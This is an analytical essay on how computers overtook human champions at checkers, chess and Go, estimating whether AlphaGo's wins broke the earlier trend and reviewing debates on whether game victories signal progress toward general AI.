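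Speed brought Deep Blue close to Kasparov's level, and expert knowledge probably made up the rest of the difference, though no one can separate their effects from twelve games. The match did not prove that Deep Blue was the better player. Its 3.5 to 2.5 win corresponds to a lead of under 60 rating points, and Kasparov led 6.5 to 5.5 over both matches combined. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) makes the same reservation and dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program's rating on the Swedish computer chess list first passed the highest human rating.

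### How the checkers title changed hands

The outcome in checkers was even less clear. The champion, Marion Tinsley, was a mathematician who had lost only a handful of games since 1950. He narrowly beat the program Chinook in a title match in 1992. They drew the first six games of their 1994 rematch before Tinsley withdrew because of ill health and gave up the title. He died of cancer the following year. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* records that Chinook won "due to human frailty".

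Chinook therefore became champion without ever winning a match against Tinsley, the best player. It defended the title in 1995 and finished far ahead of the strongest Americans at their national championship in 1996, but it did not face Tinsley at either event. In 2007, Schaeffer's group proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Its program could now get at least a draw against anybody, though the proof could not show who would have won in 1994.

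### Ke Jie and the end of the contest in Go

Go has no single world champion. By March 2016 Lee Sedol had won more international titles than anyone except Lee Changho, but Ke Jie led the rankings. Ke said that AlphaGo was weaker than he was. He played it in Wuzhen, China, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017, losing the first game by half a point and resigning the other two. The half-point margin is weak evidence of how close the players were in strength, for the same reason as Fan's narrow loss in London. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis wrote that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's evaluation, but Ke lost in 155 moves.

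By the 5% rule, three straight wins alone are consistent with Ke having been up to about 94 points stronger than AlphaGo. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) also considers a later version of AlphaGo, which beat the Wuzhen version in 89 games out of 100. Because odds multiply, that later version would be at least Ke's equal unless he could have beaten the Wuzhen version more than 89% of the time. This argument relies on games between two versions of AlphaGo, which DeepMind distrusted as a guide to results against people. The 60 online wins, three of them against Ke, are better evidence, and together with the match they leave little doubt that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke.

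### The three games side by side

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the history and pace of AI, estimated how long programs took to cross the whole range of human skill in several fields. The last column of the table gives its estimates for chess and Go.

| Game | First noted win over a strong player | Champion's defeat | Time between | Beginner to superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Nealey, 1962 | Tinsley withdraws, 1994 | 32 years | no estimate |
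| Chess | Larsen, November 1988 | Kasparov, May 1997 | 8.5 years | about 49 years |
| Go | Fan Hui, October 2015 | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 months | |
| | | Ke Jie, May 2017 | 19 months | over 30 years |

The estimates for the full range are rough. For chess, AI Impacts starts with a 1957 program rated about 800 and ends with the 2006 rating list. The 800 figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. If the chess estimate had ended with Kasparov's defeat, as the Go estimate ends with Ke's, it would have been 40 years. For Go, AI Impacts relies on informed guesses that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. Fotland, who supplied some of those guesses, warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

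Still, nobody disputes that both games took decades, which surprised some people. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes an argument, which its author once found very convincing, that a machine would cross the gap between a dull person and a genius almost at once, because that gap is tiny on any wide scale of intelligence. The times for other tasks vary a good deal. AI Impacts gives about 20 years for the video game StarCraft, from beginner to high professional level, and only 3 for sorting photographs into categories, from untrained to trained human level.

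The wide range of human skill also means that a program can beat a strong player years before it can beat everyone. Chess programs rose from 800 points in 1957 to about 2,900 in 2006, a gain of roughly 43 points a year. In 1990 Deep Thought was 300 points below Kasparov, a gap that would take seven years to close at that pace, as it did. Progress over this last stretch was therefore about average for chess programs, and slow only compared with what Berliner and Hsu had hoped.

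### Why the last stretch was so short in Go

A smaller starting gap probably doesn't explain why AlphaGo reached the top faster than chess machines did. Deep Thought was about 300 points behind Kasparov in 1990, and AlphaGo was about 356 points behind Lee in October 2015 by DeepMind's rating. The Go figure is very uncertain, but if it is about right, the two machines had similar gaps to close, which took seven years in chess and five months in Go.

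A better explanation is how each team made its program stronger. Hsu spent six months designing his first chess chip and waited another four to get it back from the factory, and his team had to find each weakness and build in a fix. DeepMind could repeat its cycle of self-play and training with each stronger version, without anyone having to find the program's mistakes and write rules against them.

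Faster machines mattered less, at least towards the end. The version that beat Ke ran on four of Google's TPU chips in a single computer, whereas the one that beat Lee had used 48, and DeepMind's ratings put it about 1,100 points higher. Those points are probably inflated, but a program that improves while using a twelfth as many chips to play must have learned something. (How much computing DeepMind spent on training is another matter.)

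Secrecy also shortened the recorded interval for Go. Chess programs had played in public since 1967, so people noticed their first win over each class of player soon after it became possible. DeepMind worked on AlphaGo for about eighteen months before anyone outside knew how good it was, and it chose when to invite a professional. Had it invited one as soon as the program stood a fair chance, the interval would have been longer, though by months and not years. The date of the first win over a champion also depended on when matches were held. IBM's machine didn't play Kasparov in 1993 or 1994, so it could not have beaten him in those years, however strong it was.

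### Whether three cases make a rule

Each game in the table took less time than the one before, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the first opponents differed so much in strength. Nealey was a good local player, Larsen had once competed for the world title, and Fan was a professional with several hundred players ranked above him.

Other starting points are just as defensible. The interval for checkers is 17 years if counted from 1977, when the Duke program beat the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in an informal game. It is 5 years if counted from the start of the Chinook project in 1989, which is shorter than in chess. The interval for chess is 19 years from the game Levy lost in 1978, or 30 from Mac Hack's win over a club player. Few people worked seriously on checkers for much of the time between Samuel and Chinook, so neglect accounts for a large part of its 32 years.

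However one counts, Go took less than two years to get from the first win over a professional without a handicap to a win over the champion, and the other two games took much longer. But only one program did this, so its speed gives no reason to expect the next game or task to go as fast. Machines also eventually won all three games, so these cases cannot show how often an early win is never followed by a win over the champion.

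Forecasts made at the time suggest only that projecting a rate of improvement works better than judging from existing programs. Kasparov in 1988 and Lee in 2016 judged from the programs they had seen and expected too little. Berliner and Hsu projected a rate of improvement, but they assumed that faster chips would raise it a great deal, and their forecasts were about five years early. Schaeffer knew the chess history well but did not assume that Go would also take eight years. He looked at how much the gap had shrunk and guessed a year or two, which was too long for the win over Lee and about right for the win over Ke.

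## Whether the win came a decade early

In chess, Berliner and Hsu expected a machine to beat Kasparov about five years earlier than one did. In Go, forecasts seem to have erred in the other direction, since Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought AlphaGo's feat was at least a decade away. If that is right, the win was a breakthrough in the sense that it came much earlier than expected. But it matters who made the forecasts and which opponent they had in mind, and we can also judge whether the win came early by comparing it with the rate at which programs had been improving.

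### Who expected a decade

Brundage names Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, as one source of the claim. Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that a program might win without a handicap in about ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. Few people knew more about computer Go, but this was a guess in an interview. A program beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015. Coulom didn't specify how strong the professional had to be, but if any professional counts, his estimate was eight or nine years too late.

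Others in the Go world had similar expectations. Toby Manning, the match referee, had thought such a win was ten years or so away, and Jon Diamond said in Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* that he hadn't expected it for "between five and ten years". Both men recalled these expectations after they knew the result, so their memories may not be exact.

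The longest forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton. He told the *New York Times* in 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. Smithsonian magazine repeated this and said the moment had arrived "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule". That is wrong even by Hut's forecast, because his hundred years would have ended in 2097, about 80 years after the win. He was also probably thinking of the best players. In an article that Deccan Herald reprinted, the journalist who had interviewed him said the 1997 piece was about why humans would long remain the champions.

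Hut's reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That fairly described the programs of 1997, but it didn't show how fast they would improve. Kasparov had made the same mistake about chess in 1988.

Some people expected a shorter wait. At a conference in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most. Superhuman play is a harder feat than beating Fan Hui, and Bowling was right, since Grace dates it to 2017. His forecast was also safe, because any date before 2020 would have fitted it.

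Alex Champandard, who attended a meeting of game-AI experts at about the same time, noted that they generally agreed Google or another large organisation could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. Although it gave no date, this was arguably the best forecast of all because it identified what would change the date.

Brundage complained that people who said the win came a decade early were relying on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". He was right that nobody had surveyed the field properly. But his counterexamples are a handful of remarks that he collected himself and published after AlphaGo beat Fan, so they are no more scientific. I think they show only that experts disagreed.

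### What the trend suggested

In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita made a more systematic forecast. He extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and found that they would pass the best humans around 2015. Brundage called this forecast one year off. By Grace's date it was two years off, still much closer than Coulom's or Hut's.

Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage conceded that anyone who repeated the exercise a year before AlphaGo's announcement would probably have chosen a later date. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly calculated that if programs kept gaining about one amateur dan a year, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Brundage doubted that extrapolations would have given ten years or more, but Bostrom's came very close.

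DeepMind's ratings support a similar conclusion. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 in 2015, 979 points below Fan and about 1,570 below Lee Sedol. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that programs had earlier been improving by about 200 Elo points a year. At that rate, they would have caught up with Fan in about five years and with Lee in about eight.

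A decade was therefore a reasonable forecast for beating the best players, but too long for beating a professional of Fan's strength. People who say the win over Fan came ten years early are probably judging it by the forecast for beating the best players, which was a harder task.

### Brundage's adjustments

Brundage considered AlphaGo impressive but thought people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before they called it a sudden advance.

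He started with hardware. Crazy Stone used no graphics processors, and he found no other Go program that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors. Facebook's was the only rival he knew of that definitely used graphics processors. Some events used far less. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* mentions one in November 2014 at which the programs ran on laptops with two cores. AlphaGo beat Fan with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. (DeepMind also tested a version with 1,920 and 280. Brundage discusses this larger version as though it were the one DeepMind finally used, but it did not play the match.)

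Brundage therefore thought that comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixed up two records, the best play a small team could get from a modest computer and the best a large team could get from a huge one. He wanted researchers to track these separately.

He also suspected that the large collection of KGS games had helped AlphaGo, but he had not checked what data other teams used. He said it would be more impressive if AlphaGo could learn from self-play alone. DeepMind achieved this in 2017 with a stronger version, AlphaGo Zero. The general approach therefore did not require human games, though the program that beat Fan may still have needed them.

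Brundage counted 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. In effort, AlphaGo was more like Deep Blue than like anything else in computer Go. He argued that we should expect a large team of experts to make progress, and so be a little less impressed when it does.

These adjustments help in judging how good DeepMind's ideas were, but they don't change the date of the win. If someone says in 2014 that a feat will take ten years and it takes less than two, the forecast was wrong, even if the feat came early because Google spent a lot of money, since predicting the date required predicting the spending as well as the science.

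Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started the same project ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have taken Go programs from amateur to superhuman level in one jump. If he is right, the size of a jump also depends partly on how long the field went without investment.

### How much of the gain came from hardware

DeepMind's *Nature* paper reports how AlphaGo's strength varied with its hardware when it had two seconds to think per move. By Brundage's account, the weakest version was rated around 2,200 and the strongest well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor was near the bottom of this range. Brundage called it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen.

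"Slightly" understates the gap a little. This version's rating of 2,200 is about 270 points above Crazy Stone's, so it should have won about 83% of games between them. But at Christiano's rate, 270 points is only about sixteen months of progress. The version that beat Fan was 1,211 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about six years of progress.

About 730 of the 940 points between the smallest version and the one that played Fan, though, came from going from one graphics processor to eight in a single computer. The version that beat Fan won 77% of its games against the eight-processor version, which corresponds to a lead of about 210 points. The single machine's rating was therefore about 2,930, still some 1,000 points above Crazy Stone. Eight graphics processors were more than most Go programmers used, but far fewer than the 176 in the cluster.

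Facebook's darkfmcts3, the best version of darkforest, used up to 64 graphics processors and was still much weaker than AlphaGo. This suggests that other teams could not have matched AlphaGo just by buying graphics processors. The comparison is imperfect, because darkfmcts3 had only eight ordinary processors and its largest version may not have been the one that earned its 5-dan rank on KGS.

Hardware is also hard to separate from method for a more basic reason, which is that turning faster hardware into stronger play takes advances in software. According to computer-go.info, faster processors made little difference to Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs could not use the extra power effectively. Tree search changed that after 2006, and neural networks later gave programs a use for graphics processors. The 730 points therefore can't all be credited to the hardware,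 or all to the method, which programmers could not have run at this scale in 2000.

Brundage proposed a better test, running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's. If they gained several hundred points, hardware would explain much of AlphaGo's lead, but if they gained very little, DeepMind's method would deserve more of the credit.

Brundage also used the scaling study to project the program's rating for the Seoul match. He extended the relationship between graphics processors and ratings to the equivalent of five minutes per move, 150 times as long as in the study. This gave a rating of around 3,500, about the same as Lee's, without any improvement to the program. The projection assumed that extra computing would remain as useful at higher levels of play, which he acknowledged might be false.

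The five minutes per move that Brundage assumed was also too long. Each side had two hours of main time in Seoul, and AlphaGo made about 93 moves in the first game, so its main time allowed an average of about 77 seconds per move. The match couldn't have tested the projection anyway, because DeepMind had also improved the networks. But Brundage was right that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, a conclusion he also based on the improvements under way and Hassabis's apparent confidence.

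### Zen and darkforest

Rival programs were also improving quickly, so AlphaGo looks less like an isolated advance. Programmers began to consider deep neural networks for Go late in 2014, according to computer-go.info. Facebook's darkforest then improved far faster than the usual one dan a year, and its developers, Tian and Zhu, saw several easy ways to improve it further. They blamed a glitch for darkforest's loss to a version of Zen in a recent tournament. Hours before DeepMind's announcement, Facebook said its program was "getting close" to beating human champions, Smithsonian magazine reported.

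This counts less against AlphaGo because Zen did not reach the 7-dan range until three months after the match in London, and in the month of the match it had lost to the German amateur Dickhut. The progress of these programs suggests that another program might have beaten a professional within a year or two, but no other was ready when AlphaGo did it.

### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years early a result arrived, compared with the earlier trend:

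$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{new level} - \text{last level}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last level}$$

Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

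The website computer-go.info publishes a series of computer Go results against people, with rules for putting them on one scale. One amateur grade equals one handicap stone, and a handicap of *n* stones is worth *n* − ½ grades. A professional 1-dan counts as amateur 6⅓ dan, and each further professional dan adds a third of a grade, so a professional 9-dan counts as amateur 9 dan.

At the end of 1997, the program Handtalk received an eleven-stone handicap and beat two of three trainee professionals. The site treats the trainees as 6-dan amateurs, so subtracting 10½ grades for the handicap puts Handtalk between 5 and 6 kyu. In March 2013, Crazy Stone received four stones and beat Yoshio Ishida, a professional 9-dan. Subtracting 3½ grades from 9 dan puts Crazy Stone at 5½ dan. Programs thus gained ten grades in about 15.3 years, or 0.65 a year.

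Fan's professional 2-dan converts to 6⅔ dan, and AlphaGo beat him without a handicap 2.6 years after Crazy Stone's win. The discontinuity is therefore

$$\frac{6.67 - 5.5}{0.65} - 2.6 \approx -0.8 \text{ years}$$

By this measure, AlphaGo's win was almost a year late. That result is hard to believe because a win shows only a program's minimum strength. The calculation treats AlphaGo as equal in strength to Fan, even though AlphaGo beat him 5–0. It also rates Ishida at his full professional rank, although Smithsonian magazine pointed out that he had not been a top player for decades. Crazy Stone's 5½ dan is therefore probably too high, and AlphaGo's 6⅔ too low.

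DeepMind's ratings avoid some of these problems because they include games between programs. AlphaGo was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, or about six years of progress at 200 points a year. DeepMind tested Crazy Stone in 2015, so if that is the last data point before AlphaGo, almost no time had passed between the two and the discontinuity is about six years. At the handicap series' slower rate of about 150 points a year, the discontinuity is about eight years.

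But programs had barely improved for some time before AlphaGo, so part of its jump made up for that slowdown. Zen needed a four-stone handicap against a 9-dan in March 2012, and Crazy Stone still played with four stones in 2014. If programs had already reached Crazy Stone's 2015 level by March 2012, AlphaGo made six years of progress in 3.6 years and was only about two and a half years early.

| Comparison | Gain | Earlier rate per year | Years elapsed | Years early |
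|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handicap results, 2013 to Fan match | 1.2 grades | 0.65 grades | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| DeepMind ratings, counted from 2012 | 1,211 points | 200 points | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| DeepMind ratings, counted from 2015 | 1,211 points | 200 points | about 0 | 6 |
| The same, at the slower rate | 1,211 points | 150 points | about 0 | 8 |

None of these figures reaches ten years. The ratings, which are the better evidence, suggest that AlphaGo was between two and eight years ahead of the trend.

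### The comparison with chess

AI Impacts applied its method to chess but not to Go. In the Swedish computer chess list, it found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The one notable jump, equal to four years, came in 2008, when faster computers and a new version of Rybka, a leading chess program, were both added to the list.

AlphaGo's jump may therefore have been larger than any on the chess list, but the comparison slightly favors AlphaGo. The Swedish testers run programs on standard hardware, so their list leaves out special machines such as Deep Blue. A fairer comparison uses the single-machine version of AlphaGo, which was about 1,000 points above Crazy Stone, or five years ahead if counted from 2015.

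Measuring AlphaGo's lead in years also obscures its size. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, so AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead would have represented 28 years of progress in chess. It represents only about six years in Go because Go programs had been improving much faster.

A method can be important without producing a large jump in progress. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend in error rates, although that trend covered only two years. Of the 38 technological trends AI Impacts examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, but it had chosen trends because they seemed likely to contain such jumps.

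### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since long before AlphaGo, argued in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that AlphaGo contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". In his view, all its parts had earlier versions, but those earlier systems would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He used Go to support a wider argument about how suddenly AI might advance.

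Christiano replied a week later, in the discussion with Cotra, that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger about four years later, and extra computing power accounted for one of those stones. On these figures, AlphaGo arrived roughly on schedule. He also thought fast progress was unsurprising in a field where people had invested so little before.

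Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress. He worried that someone had chosen the unit in hindsight because it made progress look smooth, and he thought that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo.

This answers the suspicion about hindsight, but Christiano's estimate rose when he worked in Elo points. He put the strongest version in DeepMind's 2017 paper, which he called AlphaZero, about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and something for self-play exaggerating rating differences, which left seven to nine years. His final guess was about ten, twice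 his original figure.

Separating the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui from the later ones resolves much of the disagreement. In October 2015, AlphaGo was perhaps two to eight years ahead of the earlier trend. The version that beat Lee five months later was rated 595 points higher, equal to roughly three years of earlier progress. The version that beat Ke Jie fourteen months after that gained about 1,100 more, or roughly five and a half years. Those ratings are probably inflated, but Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo broke the trend, and Christiano was right that the first win was only part of the break. By the definition AI Impacts uses, there may have been no ten-year discontinuity, because the gain came in several steps and no single step was large enough.

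### Data that would settle the question

The most useful public record is Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020), which plots the highest ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. It shows slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump on the full board in 2016, but the server was not running between 2012 and 2015. The graph therefore cannot show whether programs were stuck during those years or had already begun to improve faster.

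Researchers could fill part of the gap by running dated versions of Zen, Crazy Stone and darkforest against each other on the same hardware, then repeating the games with more processors. If they included AlphaGo, they could measure both the jump in playing strength and how much of it came from hardware. They would also need games against people, since a lead over other programs does not exactly predict a lead over human players.

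DeepMind's records would be even more informative. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the questions of whether there was a jump inside DeepMind, how many designs the company tried, and how good the second-best one was. DeepMind probably has some of the answers, because *AlphaGo tutorial slides* labels the program in the *Nature* paper version 13 and the one that played in Seoul version 18. If the earlier versions improved in small steps, the result seemed sudden mainly because DeepMind had kept its work private. A leap between two consecutive versions would support Yudkowsky much more strongly, especially if both had used the same hardware and similar amounts of training.

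## Whether winning at a game is a sign of general intelligence

A program could be far ahead of the trend at Go and still be useless at everything else. To treat a win as evidence of progress in AI generally, one needs a reason to think that whatever lets the program win would also let it do other things. With people the reason seems obvious, because someone who masters chess must have an ability to learn that would have helped them in other subjects too. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether the same inference works for machines.

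### Chess as the core of thought

In their 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that if one could devise a successful chess machine, "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They argued that chess is too complex for either player to understand completely, but open enough to analysis that each can hope to outthink the other. A machine that could handle such a game would presumably have methods that worked on other hard problems.

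Ensmenger's (2011) history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, credits the sentence to a 1973 article by Simon and Chase, but it was already in the 1958 paper. Ensmenger also points out a condition that people who quote the sentence tend to leave out. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, and valued chess programs as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". A machine that won in a quite different way would not have supported their conclusion.

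In 1950 Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. Since people generally believed that chess required thinking, he wrote, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon described one kind of program that examined every line of play to a certain depth and another that used judgement to pick out promising moves, as people do. He preferred the second kind but worked out only the first in detail, which he expected to be slow and weak. By the early 1970s programs of the first kind were winning the tournaments, and programmers had almost completely abandoned the second.

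Deep Blue was mainly the kind of chess machine that Shannon had expected to be weak. It succeeded at chess, but it did not meet the condition about reasons.

### What chess turned out to need

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might well say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled the passage while thinking about Deep Blue. He wrote that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledged that hindsight might be deceiving him.

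Hofstadter had given up this view by February 1996, when Deep Blue had won only the first game of a match against Kasparov that it went on to lose. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times report, quotes his reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He did not conclude that Kasparov was a shallow thinker, only that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, the way people can fly without flapping wings. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit on a level with music and literature, and he now ranked it lower.

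The comparison with flight supports both sides. An aeroplane flies even though its wings are stiff, but it can't land on a branch as a bird can. Whether a machine can do the other things that usually go with a skill depends on how it acquired the skill, and a good result doesn't show that.

Even an expert can misjudge how a program chose a move. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov describes how, in that first game, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", the sort of sacrifice that a player makes on instinct. But Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, so it had not sacrificed anything.

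Nearly forty years after writing about the core of intellectual endeavour, Simon was happy to say that Deep Blue thought. He told the New York Times that thinking requires selectivity, a sense of where to look for an answer, and that Deep Blue had some because it discarded useless lines. He admitted that he had expected selectivity, not brute force, to bring machines level with people. The reporter summarised the reply from John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, as "baloney". Searle considered chess mathematically trivial because both players have complete information and every position has a best move. He thought a machine that played it better than people mattered no more than a pocket calculator. He also said that human intelligence requires consciousness.

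These are separate objections. The one about perfect information would also apply to Go, but it is weaker than it sounds, because knowing that a best move exists is little help when neither people nor machines can search far enough to prove which it is. No performance of any kind would have answered the objection about consciousness, so a win at Go could not count for or against it.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

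AI researchers of the early 1960s often described their results as first steps towards a machine with human intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who lost to Mac Hack, disagreed in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that if any movement towards a goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. Each branch brings the climber measurably closer, but the method stops working at the top of the tree, and reaching the moon requires a different one. This argument does not depend on how well programs play.

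On this view, a rating that rises every year for forty years can't show that chess programs are on the way to general intelligence. Ensmenger notes that AI researchers emphasized Dreyfus's own defeat at chess, which was irrelevant to his larger critique. A better reply is that the argument shows only that a step may lead nowhere. Someone could have made the same argument about the first short aeroplane flights as steps towards crossing the Atlantic, and would have been wrong. One has to look at the method to tell whether early progress can lead to the goal.

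John McCarthy, who had taken David Levy's bet, did look at the method. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory, starts from a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 called chess the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists study *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, because it is cheap and breeds quickly, and what they learn from it applies to other animals. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

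He listed three things that human players do and that programs would need for harder problems:

- They consider only the promising moves. Chess programs had mostly given this up around 1969, because early ones sometimes threw out good moves.
- They treat a move as bad if a similar move failed in a parallel position, unless something has changed. An early Soviet program did this, but its successors spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
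- They divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each part somewhat separately.

To show the value of the last of these, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play almost as well as on a normal board, but existing kinds of program could not search deeply on it.

McCarthy thought the fixation on winning tournaments had harmed the science, but he considered some chess research worthwhile, such as Barbara Liskov's work on endgames. She found that the advice in chess books is more a way of telling whether one position is an improvement on another than a procedure to follow. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

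AlphaGo does fairly well by McCarthy's criteria. Its policy network did the first thing he had asked for, concentrating the search on a few promising moves. He had also written that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary for Go" and that nobody knew how to make computers do it effectively. DeepMind never programmed AlphaGo to do this, so either the networks learned something equivalent from examples or it wasn't necessary. McCarthy, a founder of the field who was unenthusiastic about Deep Blue, was therefore at least partly wrong about what programmers would have to work out before a machine could play Go well. Hofstadter had made a similar mistake about chess.

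Ensmenger explains how chess research came to favour speed. Deep searching was simple to program (one 1976 chess program fitted into 1,024 bytes), and it improved with every new computer without requiring new ideas. He calls the improvement linear, but by the rule that Deep Blue's builders used, ratings rose much more slowly than speed. Ratings and tournaments let researchers show this progress to the public and funders when other branches of AI had little to show. So researchers pursued higher ratings, and in Ensmenger's judgement the effort produced little fundamental theory.

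Nobody can know what the same people would have discovered if they had worked on something else. Samuel's research on checkers shows that researchers can get ideas about learning from a game if they look for them, and Ensmenger blames the way programmers approached chess more than the game itself. His history suggests caution about milestones, because once a win becomes the goal, people find the easiest way to win, which may have little to do with why anyone cared about the game.

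### Go becomes the next test

Eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat at chess, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) said that a computer beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was beginning to become "as good as the real thing".

He argued by elimination that if search fails in Go and people succeed by intuition, a program that beats them must have something like intuition. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need about a year and a half per move to look 14 moves ahead, even after skipping most of the possibilities, and the search still wouldn't show who was winning. Expert players judge positions by recognising patterns. David Fotland, whose program The Many Faces of Go contained some 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, said, "You have to make a program play smart like a person."

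This is a better argument than the old one about chess, because it includes a claim about method. It was also largely right. AlphaGo did need learned judgement, and even without looking ahead, its policy network could beat a program that did. The mistake was to think that such judgement comes only as part of a general intelligence, since AlphaGo had it only for Go. A few years later, in The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing’s Future* (2002), Fotland made a more modest claim that is much easier to defend. He said that writing a strong Go program would teach people more about making computers think like humans than writing a strong chess program would.

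### Why Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as a warning

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people sometimes asked him for signs that AI would soon match human intelligence. He said the win was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue or robotic cars.

His main reason was that people play Go very intuitively, with brains that did not evolve for the game, so their skill comes from a way of learning that generalises well. If a neural network could do something similar, perhaps its way of learning generalised well too. He added that a single design had already learned to play many old computer games, a reference to work like DeepMind's DQN. Following Silver and colleagues, he also thought the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend, although two to eight years is a better estimate.

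Yudkowsky concluded from AlphaGo's result that human intelligence might be less complicated than people had assumed, and that current algorithms might be touching on its foundations. He did not claim that AlphaGo was close to general intelligence, or that deep learning would be the final method. He said he had earlier told people privately that a sharply above-trend result at Go from a neural algorithm would be a warning sign. A prediction made in advance deserves more weight than an explanation made afterwards, but there is only his word that he made this one. He suggested that a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs could be the next sign.

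A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* replied that this "proves too much", since someone could have said the same when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess. That is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky had set Deep Blue aside and his argument applies only to programs that learned. But Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon, which used a neural network, had also learned their games, and neither brought general AI noticeably closer in the years that followed. AlphaGo was different because people had thought Go was so intuitive, but people have often been wrong about what a game requires.

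### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated Yudkowsky years earlier about "foom", their term for a single AI suddenly racing ahead of the rest of the world, and whether it might happen. When Yudkowsky claimed on Facebook that progress in Go supported his side, Hanson answered in *How Different AGI Software*.

Hanson measures a general AI by what it could do in an economy. It would need nearly human competence at almost every mental task that matters there, a range closer to a nation's than a firm's. Small, secretive teams occasionally make a big jump in a single product, such as a washing machine or a piece of software, but a nation combines so many products that no single jump matters much, and it grows steadily. A Go program has the range of an ordinary software product, so a sudden gain by a small team at DeepMind was not unusual and did not suggest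 that a small team could suddenly produce something as broad as an economy. Hanson said he would change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed some kinds of AI making unusually large jumps together with unusual breadth.

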